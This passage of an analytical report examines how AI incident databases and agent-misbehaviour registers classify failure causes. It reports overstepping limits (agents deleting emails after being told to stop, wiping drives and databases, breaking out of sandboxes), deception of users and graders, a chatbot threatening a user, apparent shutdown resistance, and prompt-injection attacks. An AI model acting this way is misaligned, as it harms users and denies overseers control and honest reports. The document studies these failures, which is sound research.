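
### Where the refund chatbot would go

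The next table applies the six schemes to the refund chatbot. The placements are an interpretation, and "loosely" marks a poor fit. Several of the schemes deal with disasters, so the coat example only tests their logic.

| Scheme | It did not know the policy | A customer pasted in a fake notice | It learned to please customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Mistake | Misuse | Misalignment |
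| Shah and Krakovna | Capability misgeneralisation | No category | Specification gaming |
| Hendrycks | Organisational risk, loosely | Malicious use, loosely | Rogue AI |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction | Malicious use, loosely | Malfunction |
| Stamos | Accident | Misuse, loosely | Alignment |
| BlueDot Impact | No heading | No heading | Loss of control, loosely |

Only Bengio and colleagues put the plain error and the wrong objective under the same main heading. A policymaker who remembers only the word "malfunction" may expect better-informed models to fix both, but they would fix only the plain error.

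The six schemes cover attacks on the model least well, because none has a main heading for them. Grouping these attacks with misuse under "malicious use" hides the fact that the two problems can need different fixes. A model that helps a fraudster may need to refuse more often, whereas one that falls for a fake notice needs to get better at recognising whose instructions to follow.

The gap may exist because attacks on AI have their own specialists and catalogues, such as NIST's. Stamos's slides list AI security, whose key question is how people can hack AI, as one of four professional communities but not as one of the four kinds of safety problem. A student who takes only the safety course could easily miss this topic.

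### General AI literacy

Teaching for a general audience tends to be organised around what learners should be able to do. UNESCO's 2024 competency framework for students has four strands: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and AI system design. The draft AI literacy framework that the OECD and the European Commission published in May 2025 also has four: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. Both are sensible ways to plan a curriculum, but neither divides failures by cause, so teachers have to do that in individual lessons.

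The most familiar advice is to check an AI system's answers against another source. This works whatever the cause of the error, since a customer who looks up the refund policy will discover the false promise in all three versions of the story. But the advice usually comes with the explanation that AI makes things up, which fits only one of those versions. A pupil who thinks chatbots go wrong only because they lack information will expect a better-informed chatbot to be more truthful. The MASK experiments gave reason to doubt this, because the models often stated falsehoods even when they had the correct information. Checking answers also doesn't protect a pupil who gives an AI assistant a document containing hidden instructions, if the assistant acts on them before it answers.

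*Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (2026) recommends linking technical systems, harms to society and job skills, both within and across courses. The causes of failures would fit naturally into the link between technical systems and harms. A lesson could start from a false promise, a harm that anyone can understand, and work back to the ratings or the pasted notice that produced it.

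### What happened when students studied real incidents

One way to teach students about AI failures is to show them many examples. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) describes a trial of this approach at Carnegie Mellon University, using a public collection of reports about harm and near-harm from AI. Most of the students, who were taking a graduate elective on AI and society, had technical backgrounds, but 73% had no previous training in AI ethics.

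The class lasted 80 minutes. Each student read summaries of ten incidents, chose one and answered six questions about it in a word or two each. The questions covered the source of the story, the incident's field, its nature, who was at least partly responsible, who was harmed and how anyone had dealt with it. Teams of four then looked for an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it. Before and after the class, the students chose the value they thought was most urgent for the responsible use of AI. Thirty students answered both times.

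| Most urgent value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 12 |
| Fairness | 9 | 6 |
| Transparency | 6 | 3 |
| Accountability and governance | 3 | 6 |
| Privacy | 3 | 2 |
| Performance and efficiency | 0 | 1 |

Twelve of the 30 students changed their answer. Two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.22 and 0.34, so shifts at least this large would occur by chance about a fifth to a third of the time if the class had no effect. Feffer and colleagues reasonably call for larger studies. The study had no control group, so the discussion with classmates could have changed students' minds as much as the database did. Two of the three researchers also taught the course, and they acknowledge that students may have felt obliged to support the research. The clearest result is that two thirds of students said they were more motivated to take the course, and none said they were less motivated.

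The study measured awareness and priorities, not the ability to diagnose causes. Its definition of "safety" covered both reliable performance and preventing harm, so a vote for safety could reflect concern about any of the three causes. The worksheet had no question about why the incident had happened. Answers to the closest question, about the "nature" of the incident, were a mixture of events ("car accident"), harms ("racial bias") and causes ("adversarial attack").

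The student who wrote "adversarial attack" was describing a self-driving incident and named Tesla, not an attacker, as the responsible party. That may have been fair, since a carmaker should expect some attacks. But the worksheet's wording also favoured that answer, because its examples of responsible parties were people who had developed, deployed or used the system, which leaves out an outsider who tampers with it.

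The cases a course uses may matter as much as its categories. Feffer and colleagues suspect that students moved towards safety and accountability because the database contained so many car accidents and similar failures, most of which had no serious consequences for those at fault. Of the 31 incidents students chose, the researchers classed 16 as safety problems and 8 as fairness problems. A class that read mainly about prompt injections might have become more concerned about security.

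Later research has added little. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) surveys how people have used the database and cites only one classroom evaluation, by Feffer and colleagues. No study appears to have tested whether the categories students learn affect the causes they find. In a simple experiment, researchers could teach different schemes to randomly chosen groups, give every group the same refund transcripts, logs and training records, and compare the causes and repairs that the students propose. One group should learn no scheme, because headings of any kind might make students settle on a cause too soon.

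## How public incident databases record causes

The Carnegie Mellon students took their cases from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection. Hoffmann reports that it opened in November 2020 and had more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the database's editors accept any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The editors group reports of the same event under one number, and researchers can then label the incident using one or more taxonomies.

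In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian worker who had written "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's automatic translation had turned the greeting into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* quotes a Haaretz report that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 72. Its *Report 1301* is one of 26 reports that editors filed under this incident, with the title "Facebook translates 'good morning' into 'attack them', leading to arrest". The title attributes the arrest to the translation and leaves out the officers who relied on it.

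### From a news story to a technical cause

In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor use this arrest to demonstrate their Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme, which has separate labels for what a system was meant to do, how its makers built it and why it failed technically.

An annotator starts with the goal, which news reports nearly always reveal. In this example, it was "Translation". The annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as gender bias in Google Translate and a Chinese app that translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur. Those cases and expert knowledge of how translation systems work suggest the likely methods. One report mentioned that Facebook had recently switched to neural networks, so the example has the labels "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning". Finally, the annotator looks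 up incidents that share these methods and infers the technical causes. For the arrest, these were "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data", which fit a reporter's remark that Arabic's many dialects make it hard for machines to translate.

The annotator attaches a passage from the reports to each label, explains the choice in a comment and marks the label as "known" or "potential". A known cause almost certainly contributed to the failure, and a potential one probably did. Annotators can create new tags as they go. This lets the scheme keep up with new technology, but a cause may be missing only because nobody has thought of a tag for it.

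Looking up similar incidents helps annotators when they have little evidence, but it can lead them to repeat old mistakes. If they have blamed twenty translation errors on limited data, they will probably blame the next one on limited data, even if its cause was a wrong objective. The earlier labels show what usually goes wrong, but they are not evidence about the new case.

Pittaras and McGregor first applied the scheme to 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. Just over half the labels were only "potential". Incidents had 3.8 technical causes on average, which supports the view that real failures rarely have just one. Labelling took 20 to 30 minutes when annotators also had to create tags, and 3 to 5 minutes when suitable tags existed.

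By 2024, 188 of more than 750 incidents, or about a quarter, had GMF labels, according to Paeth and colleagues. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists the technical causes that annotators have assigned most often.

| Known cause | Incidents | Potential cause | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization Failure | 68 | Limited Dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe Exposure or Access | 47 | Distributional Bias | 25 |
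| Lack of Transparency | 42 | Generalization Failure | 24 |
| Distributional Bias | 39 | Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | 20 |
| Misinformation Generation Hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

None of these common tags refers to adversarial data or a misaligned objective. The table would include a tag for either if it covered more than 36 incidents as a known cause or more than 15 as a potential one, so such tags are uncommon or absent. The name of the most common tag, "Generalization Failure", fits both capability misgeneralisation and goal misgeneralisation.

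The labeled incidents also mostly involve older kinds of AI. Annotators identified visual object detection as a known technology in 74 incidents, but a chatbot as the known goal in only 18. The scheme covers only technical causes. Paeth and colleagues point out that this excludes malicious uses such as deepfakes, where the AI works as designed. It also excludes the police's failure to have someone read the Arabic.

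### Who caused the harm, and whether they meant to

A scheme from MIT covers far more incidents, because a language model applies it. The scheme uses the categories of Slattery and colleagues' AI Risk Repository. Each incident gets one of seven risk domains, a narrower subdomain, and three labels about causes. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page showed these counts in July 2026, when the scheme covered 988 incidents.

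| Label | What it records | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | What reports present as the main cause | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Whether the outcome was expected from pursuing a goal | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | When the risk arose | After deployment 958, before deployment 22, other 8 |

Value failures fall under subdomain 7.1 (AI that pursues its own goals), capability failures under 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness), and adversarial failures under 2.2 (attacks), which is part of the privacy and security domain. The definition of 7.1 mentions reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation.

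The classifier rarely assigns incidents to the subdomain for AI pursuing its own goals. Domain 7, which covers AI safety, failures and limitations, had 261 of the 988 incidents, and 253 of those were in subdomain 7.3. At most 8 incidents, or 0.8% of the total, can be about AI pursuing its own goals, because the remaining 8 also include any classified under dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency or the welfare of AI systems. Few incidents can be classified as attacks either, because the whole privacy and security domain had only 76.

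The true share of AI incidents caused by wrong objectives may be higher than 1%, because many other subdomains are defined by the harmful output instead of its cause, and the classifier has to choose one. For example, all three versions of the refund promise could go under "false or misleading information", including the one where the model had learned to please customers.

In February 2023, Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany who had published the hidden rules of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, asked the chatbot what it knew about him. It called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality" and said its rules mattered more than not harming him. The AI Incident Database records the chatbot's threats as *Incident 503*, with the labels "exposure to toxic content", "AI" and "unintentional", and no GMF labels.

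"Toxic content" accurately describes a threat but doesn't identify its cause. Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which suggests it was unreliable. The remark about its rules could indicate a wrong objective. Von Hagen was also testing the chatbot's limits, so an investigator would want to know how much his messages contributed.

The label for intent is also ambiguous because its definition doesn't specify whose goal matters. When a criminal clones a voice to commit fraud, the theft is an expected outcome of the criminal's goal. When a model deceives its graders to get a higher score, the deception is an expected outcome of the model's goal, though not of its developer's. Both could count as intentional. If a shop's chatbot learned to please customers, the promises it makes them could be intentional given that learned goal but unintentional given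 the shop's.

In principle, combining the labels should solve this. An incident marked as both "AI" and "intentional" ought to involve a model with a goal of its own. The published totals show that the combination usually means something else. Of the 416 intentional incidents, at most 281 can have a human as the main cause and at most 8 can have "other". The number marked as both intentional and caused by AI is therefore at least

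416 − 281 − 8 = 127

At most 8 of those can be in the subdomain for AI pursuing its own goals, so at least 119 are in other subdomains. Many of these are presumably frauds and deepfakes, where the intent label describes the criminal's intent and the entity label describes the AI tool. Someone searching the database for "AI" and "intentional" to find value failures would mostly find other kinds of incidents.

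### Checking the automatic labels

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the automatic labelling first worked. A Claude model read all the reports about an incident, summarised them and assigned the domain, subdomain and causal labels. In a second request, the model rated the severity of the harm. The tool stored a short justification for each decision so people could trace its mistakes. In spot-checks, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20% of incidents. Mylius traced some of the larger disagreements to sparse or inconsistent reports.

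MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a later, more formal test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently labelled 10 incidents, using only the reports in the database. They then discussed their disagreements and reached a consensus label for each item. The team compared eight language models with that consensus, using the reviewers' agreement before discussion as a baseline.

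All eight models comfortably beat the baseline for entity, intent and timing. On subdomains, the models that fell short missed the baseline by about one incident in ten. Agreement between the reviewers was modest in places. For severity of harm it was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a level statisticians usually call "fair". Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model, giving the same label on repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

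This baseline is easier to beat than it sounds, because the team compared the models with the consensus but compared the reviewers with each other. Suppose the two reviewers chose the same subdomain for 6 of the 10 incidents and settled the other 4 by adopting each reviewer's choice twice. Each reviewer would then match the consensus on 8. A model that matched it on 7 would beat the baseline of 6 but do worse than either reviewer.

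The test also measured whether the labels agreed, not whether they were true. The reviewers and the models worked from the same reports, so all of them could agree on a cause that an investigation would rule out. Only two of the 10 incidents came from the domain that includes both wrong goals and lack of capability. The results therefore provide very little evidence about whether a model can tell these causes apart. MIT plans a larger study and suggests scoring how relevant each category is to an incident instead of choosing one. Scoring each category would suit mixed cases such as the Bing threats much better.

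An incident's label can change after it is recorded. An earlier copy of the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page had 270 incidents in the domain for AI safety and failures and 157 under malicious actors. By July 2026, the first count had fallen to 261 and the second had risen to 283. New incidents can explain the rise but not the fall, so somebody must have removed, merged or relabelled some of the old ones.

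### Why the trends are hard to read

In MIT's charts, the share of incidents from lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share from fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year. A falling share doesn't establish that AI systems have become more reliable, though they may have, and criminals may also have become more active. If the database gained 100 capability failures every year while annual frauds rose from 50 to 200, capability failures would fall from 67% to 33% of the two combined, even though their number stayed the same.

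Changes in absolute numbers are also hard to interpret. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. News coverage also favours sudden and dramatic events over slow or widespread harm. For example, a newspaper will probably report a single self-driving car crash but may never mention a refund chatbot that makes a thousand small false promises.

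One entry can also represent many cases of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2025 entries included individual suicides, safety tests and broader accounts, one of which was based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The team estimated that these 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold and the estimated number of cases at least five-thousandfold, but neither figure measures how much more dangerous the chatbots had become.

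### Georgetown's six mechanisms

Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, comes closer to recording how harm happens. Hoffmann studied more than 200 incidents from the database, identified six recurring mechanisms, then checked them against a random sample of 200. The right-hand column below is an interpretation.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Closest kind of failure |
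|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds the system to do harm | None, because the system does its job |
| AI misuse | A user turns the system to harm against the developer's wishes | Misuse |
| Attack on an AI system | An attacker manipulates the system | Adversarial failure |
| AI failure | The system makes an error, malfunctions or produces biased output | Capability or value failure |
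| Failure of human oversight | People don't catch or overrule a bad output | Operator failure |
| Integration harm | A working system has harmful side effects in its setting | Operator failure or misspecified objective |

Unlike GMF, this scheme also covers failures by the people around the model. In one of Hoffmann's cases, a voice recognition system checked for cheating in an English test taken by immigrants to the UK and flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. The human reviewers should have realized from that figure that something was wrong, but they declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas as a result. By the same reasoning, the "good morning" arrest would be both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight, since one incident can have several mechanisms.

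AI failure was the most common mechanism, with 89 of the 200 incidents. In the MIT scheme, a much smaller share, a quarter of incidents, fall under lack of capability or robustness. The two figures are compatible because Hoffmann's category also includes bias and threats, which have other headings in the MIT scheme.

In another 48 incidents, someone had clearly used AI to do harm, but Hoffmann couldn't tell whether this was misuse or harm by design. A fake nude image, for example, might come from an app made for that purpose or from a general image generator that a user misused. The picture looks the same either way, and the press rarely knows which model produced it. The distinction determines whether a remedy should start with the developer or the user.

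The boundary between unintentional and intentional harm is also uncertain. Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum that includes negligence and recklessness, but the scheme requires a choice between the two ends. Hoffmann assumed harm was unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary. This is a reasonable rule for a researcher who can't see a company's internal decisions, but it means some "unintentional" labels reflect missing evidence.

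### Where misspecified objectives end up

None of the six mechanisms is a wrong objective, so cases that may involve one are spread among the six. Hoffmann classes chatbots that threaten users as AI failures, along with faulty face recognition and software that miscalculated care for disabled people in Arkansas. A court found errors in how the Arkansas software handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and correcting them would fix the calculation. A chatbot's threats may need a different correction if training rewarded the wrong kind of answer, but they get the same label.

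Starbucks's scheduling software is under a different heading, integration harm. The software assigned shifts based on predicted customer numbers, putting cost savings ahead of workers' need for predictable hours. Employees' schedules changed constantly and at short notice, and their weekly hours and income varied widely. The software was apparently doing what it was built to do, so lack of capability doesn't explain the harm.

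If Starbucks wanted both low costs and tolerable schedules, the software's objective was misspecified, because it optimised only for costs. If Starbucks cared only about costs, the software had the objective its owner intended, and the harm came from a conflict between the company and its staff. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that Starbucks meant to cause hardship, but that leaves open how much hardship it would have accepted.

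Amazon's search engine is a similar case. It was only supposed to promote popular and relevant products, but an audit found that it ranked products containing vaccine misinformation above accurate ones. Popularity is an imperfect measure of what a customer searching for health information needs, just as satisfaction ratings are an imperfect measure of whether an answer about refunds is honest. Hoffmann classes this as integration harm too. Hoffmann puts online marketplaces accused of rigging their search results to favour their own brands under harm by design, because they allegedly intended that result.

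Counting either AI failures or integration harms would therefore not give the number of misspecified objectives. Someone would have to reread the incidents in both groups and judge whether each system was competently pursuing the wrong objective, and for many incidents the reports would not include enough information to tell.

### What 499 generative AI incidents recorded

For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) read the incidents by hand. They combined the AI Incident Database with a similar collection, AIAAIC, and kept the 499 incidents that involved generative AI. Two researchers labelled a tenth of these together as practice, then labelled the rest independently and resolved every disagreement by discussion. They could give each incident as many causes as applied from a list of 14 "failure modes".

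Malicious use was the most common category, with 198 incidents. Most of the patterns described in this group involved deepfakes, including impersonation, scams and sexual images made without consent. Problematic collection and use of data accounted for 86 incidents, undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI for 80, hallucination for 56, and lack of robustness against adversarial prompts for 19.

This list distinguishes a capability failure from an attack better than the GMF tags do, but it has no failure mode for a wrong objective. The closest is "failure to comply with contextual norms", which applied to 36 incidents and covers systems that don't meet users' expectations, for example by producing gibberish. A chatbot that flatters users or grants every refund would fit poorly, because it may be giving users what they expect.

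Allowing several causes per incident proved useful in cases where lawyers submitted false, AI-generated information to a court. Li and colleagues labelled these as both hallucination and improper use, because the model had invented the information and the lawyer hadn't checked it. They regard both causes as necessary for the harm. A counterfactual test would give the same result, since either a correct answer or a careful lawyer would have kept the false information out of court.

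The study is less strict about evidence of harm. When reports didn't establish whether harm had occurred, the researchers assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and the researchers assumed that the decision was wrong and that the owner suffered badly from it. They also acknowledge that they often couldn't infer the cause of a harm from the available information, so their counts are best read as a record of what reporters thought had gone wrong.

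### Databases kept by security specialists

Attacks are uncommon in these general collections partly because security specialists record them elsewhere. MITRE ATLAS, run by the US research organisation MITRE, catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Like the NIST catalogue, it is useful only once somebody suspects an attack.

Paeth and colleagues describe the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) as a collection of weaknesses in AI systems, inspired by the standard public list of software vulnerabilities. Its scope includes cases that involved no attacker. For example, AVID has an entry on the Starbucks scheduling software, which it imported from the AI Incident Database. AVID classifies the case under the "Performance" risk domain, with subcategories for psychological and socioeconomic safety.

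AVID's label, "performance," is an odd description of software that seems to have performed as intended. It directs attention to the system's quality, while Hoffmann's label, "integration harm," directs it to the workplace. Neither label records that the objective left out the workers. Anyone who combined the two databases would also count this event twice unless they noticed that it appears in both.

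### Whether several partial schemes are enough

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* defends using several taxonomies at once. Conflicting definitions of an incident cause trouble because they determine legal duties, but taxonomies can differ harmlessly if they cover different things, such as why an incident happened and what harm it did. Reasonable people may also classify the same event differently, so a database that shows several classifications gives a more accurate picture than one that allows only a single classification.

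The "good morning" arrest supports this defence, because the GMF labels and Hoffmann's mechanisms explain it better together than either does alone. The labels suggest why the translation went wrong, and the mechanisms cover the officers' failure to check it.

But the benefit depends on applying the schemes to the same incidents, and none of the schemes hosted by the AI Incident Database covers its whole collection. For example, the Bing threats have MIT labels but no GMF labels. Several schemes can also share a gap, which another scheme of the same kind would not fill. A wrong objective is at best an uncommon tag in GMF, accounts for at most 8 incidents in the MIT counts, and has no category of its own in the studies by Hoffmann or by Li and colleagues.

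It also wouldn't add evidence, since all these schemes rely mainly on public reports. A news story about the refund chatbot would probably include the customer's screenshot and a statement from the shop, but it would be unlikely to include the chatbot's standing instructions, its training ratings, or the results of running the conversation a hundred times. An investigator would need those to tell the possible causes apart.

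Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts unavailable to outsiders from facts that nobody can obtain. A company may know which version of a model was running and choose not to publish it. But a deployer may never have kept the relevant logs, or somebody may have destroyed them. Incidents that last for years add another difficulty, because the system may have gone through several versions, each with its own faults. Even establishing that the AI caused the harm requires judging what would have happened without the AI.

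Since so much is unknown, a good scheme should often leave the cause undecided. The MIT classifier labeled intent "other", its label for unclear cases, in only 12 of 988 incidents (about 1%). Hoffmann left 48 of 200 (24%) undecided between misuse and harm by design. The two questions are different, but both depend on evidence about people's intentions that reporters seldom have, so Hoffmann's higher figure is easier to believe.

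GMF's confidence labels are a better approach, because editors can revise them as evidence arrives. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users in 2025, an annotator reading the news could have recorded a misspecified objective as a potential cause. After OpenAI published its account of the causes, the annotator could have added that evidence and reconsidered the label. But somebody has to return to old incidents, and most companies don't publish such accounts.

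Hoffmann wants governments to require incident reports that include details of the AI system involved. Paeth and colleagues expect that such reports would still lack some information, because developers and deployers don't always know why their systems failed.

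## How registers of agent misbehaviour judge intent

General incident databases seldom establish whether an AI system made a mistake or pursued something its user didn't want. Several newer registers focus on AI agents, and some of them try to make this distinction. A widely shared case from early 2026, described in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao et al., 2026), illustrates the difficulty. An agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, began deleting emails from the inbox of an alignment director at Meta. She told it several times to stop, but it kept going and had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she got to her computer and ended the process.

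Her phone would have shown the same thing in any of three cases. The agent may have understood her messages and carried on, which would suggest a value failure. It may have failed to connect them with what it was doing, which would be a capability failure. Or the software around the model may not have passed the messages on in time.

### Searching social media for scheming

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London research organisation, runs the Loss of Control Observatory. The observatory looks for scheming, which is the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe the observatory's prototype in *Scheming in the wild*. They expected news-based databases to miss technical incidents that did little measurable harm, so they collected users' own posts on X.

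The team began with posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting either scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. This produced 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, told to keep anything doubtful, reduced them to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the text and images of each remaining post and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. The team merged reports of the same event among the 895 posts that scored 5 or more, which left 698 incidents. The inbox deletion accounted for 112 posts.

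| Score | What the post has to show | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | No evidence, or an innocent explanation that remains plausible | Not counted |
| 5 | Scheming-related behaviour is likelier than an innocent explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of something that is clearly not an ordinary error | 29 |
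| 8 | The same, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, covert and strategic behaviour | 0 |

The boundary for judging intent lies between scores of 4 and 5. The scoring prompt instructed the model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, and to give 0 to jailbreaks and prompt injections unless the AI went beyond what the attacker had engineered. Nearly three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, so the total depends heavily on this boundary. Raising the threshold to 6 would have left 182 incidents, and raising it to 7 would have left 30.

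An incident counts if it shows either misalignment or covertness, even if it doesn't meet the definition of scheming. The prompt's definition of misalignment includes a single action that differs from what the user asked for. Many plain mistakes fit that definition, so only the instruction about ordinary errors excludes them.

Some of the 698 incidents still seem to be mistakes. In one, a Claude script deleted about ten times as many bookmarks as intended. In another, Claude deleted a Downloads folder because it hadn't checked for symlinks (files that point to other locations). Both sound like programming errors. In a third, a user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted an entire drive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues themselves write that the agent "misinterpreted" the instruction.

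They say the boundary between "bad at following instructions" and "pursuing different goals" is inherently blurred, and they accept that poor comprehension might better explain the most damaging cases, such as deleted databases. They expect that explanation to become less plausible as models improve.

The check of the scoring doesn't show how many errors got through. Two experts and nine language models scored 52 posts. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70 out of 1, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their consensus, but this comparison favours the model, as in MIT's test. The statistic also weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point difference has 1/81 the weight of the largest possible one, even though the difference between a 4 and a 5 decides whether an incident is counted.

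Small error rates matter because the pool of posts is so large. If the model wrongly passed one in every 400 of the 183,420 posts, that would produce

183,420 ÷ 400 ≈ 459

false reports, about half of the 895. A test on 52 posts could not detect an error rate that low.

### Why the counts are not rates

The observatory found 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening, the team's measure of how much people were discussing scheming, rose only 1.7-fold. The rise in incidents remained significant after the team controlled for this discussion and for negative posts about AI in general, so more discussion probably doesn't explain it.

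Greater use of agents might explain the 4.9-fold rise in incidents. OpenClaw and several new coding models came out during those months, and nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks agents attempted. If agents did ten times as much work, the number of incidents per task would have roughly halved. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that their method can't reliably track changes in models' propensity to scheme.

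A post may also appear long after the event it describes. The team split a group of five posts about the coding service Replit and counted each post as a separate incident. One was a round-up of several agents' mistakes, and two were later reports of events already covered in the group. The best known of these events, the deletion of a company's production database, happened in July 2025, before the collection period began. A few such cases hardly change a total of 698, but the team manually checked only groups of three or more posts.

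Later counts have the same limits. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported more than 300 cases for July 2026, almost double June's total, and noted that the observatory relies on posts on X. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2026) puts the July figure at 306 and the running total at 1,664.

Reports that repeat these numbers tend to omit the uncertainty about intent. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes the July cases as incidents in which AI systems "escaped user control, lied, ignored instructions, or acted harmfully". Under the scoring rules in *Scheming in the wild*, this was only the more likely explanation in a typical case.

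### METR's scales of overreach and deception

METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, keeps a much smaller catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which listed 44 cases in June 2026. METR began collecting cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. A case qualifies only if the agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention.

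The catalogue scores each case on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) or using resources it wasn't meant to have. Deception covers what it did to avoid detection or conceal evidence, including lying to users, discouraging them from investigating, and choosing a method because it was less likely to be detected (METR, 2026).

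Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers conduct within the task's bounds, and the highest covers resisting an active investigation or a shutdown attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each case within its tier, rating overreach by how hard it would be for a person to do and deception by how hard it would be to discover.

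Applying these tiers is easier than judging motive directly, because investigators can check what a monitor would have caught. But the definition of overreach includes "knowingly", so someone has to rule out confusion before scoring begins. The scales then measure how serious the conduct was, and a high score adds no evidence that it was deliberate.

Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None involved an effective attempt to disable monitors or erase evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

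The cases are not a representative sample. METR took 18 from its own tests, choosing the most interesting after a quick review of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. It had full transcripts of these 18, so its judgement about intent is more reliable for them. Another 24 came from public documents, many of which gave very little information. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany its models), which probably reflects how much the company publishes more than how its models compare with others. Companies supplied the last 2 anonymously. Seven of the public cases involved Claude Opus 4.7, the model that did the grading.

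### When the developer decides what to disclose

Most of METR's evidence is available only because a developer chose to release it. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised that within weeks it would have a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

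According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define when and how it shares misalignment incidents, "not just misalignment properties of our models". A property here is a tendency that shows up in testing, such as lying under pressure, while an incident is a particular event. When an agent causes an incident, the developer may not know which property, if any, was responsible.

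This creates a problem for any disclosure rule that applies only to misalignment, because the developer has to diagnose the event before deciding whether the rule covers it. A company that attributes the wiki posts to a software bug could leave them out in good faith. A rule based on conduct, such as "an agent wrote to an outside website without permission", would require disclosure before anyone had settled the cause. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

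OpenAI also sends automatic safety alerts to businesses that build on its models. In its guide, OpenAI tells them to treat the alert's category as "a concern to investigate" and to check their own tool records. The alert may give no reason and never includes a transcript. A notice that OpenAI has paused a request doesn't confirm that the agent stopped or that anyone reversed its earlier actions.

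Outside analysts can make the opposite mistake and diagnose too much. IST grouped the Hugging Face break-in with incidents reported by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and rated all three at the same level on its loss-of-control scale. It listed deception, goal misgeneralisation and scheming among the behaviours involved, and stressed that nobody had specifically authorised the agents' actions. But some of the prompts in the UK case were misconfigured, so an operator failure may have contributed. Investigators could test this by rerunning the agents with corrected prompts. A group label isn't a safe substitute for that test, because clearer wording removed most of the apparent resistance to shutdown in earlier experiments.

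### Recording what happened instead

Two projects avoid judging motive. One is *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 487 events from 2022 to 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. It records who or what acted, how the event became public, which part of the system was involved and whether anyone was harmed. EchoLeak counts as a demonstration because no customer is known to have lost data, while the Replit database deletion counts as real harm.

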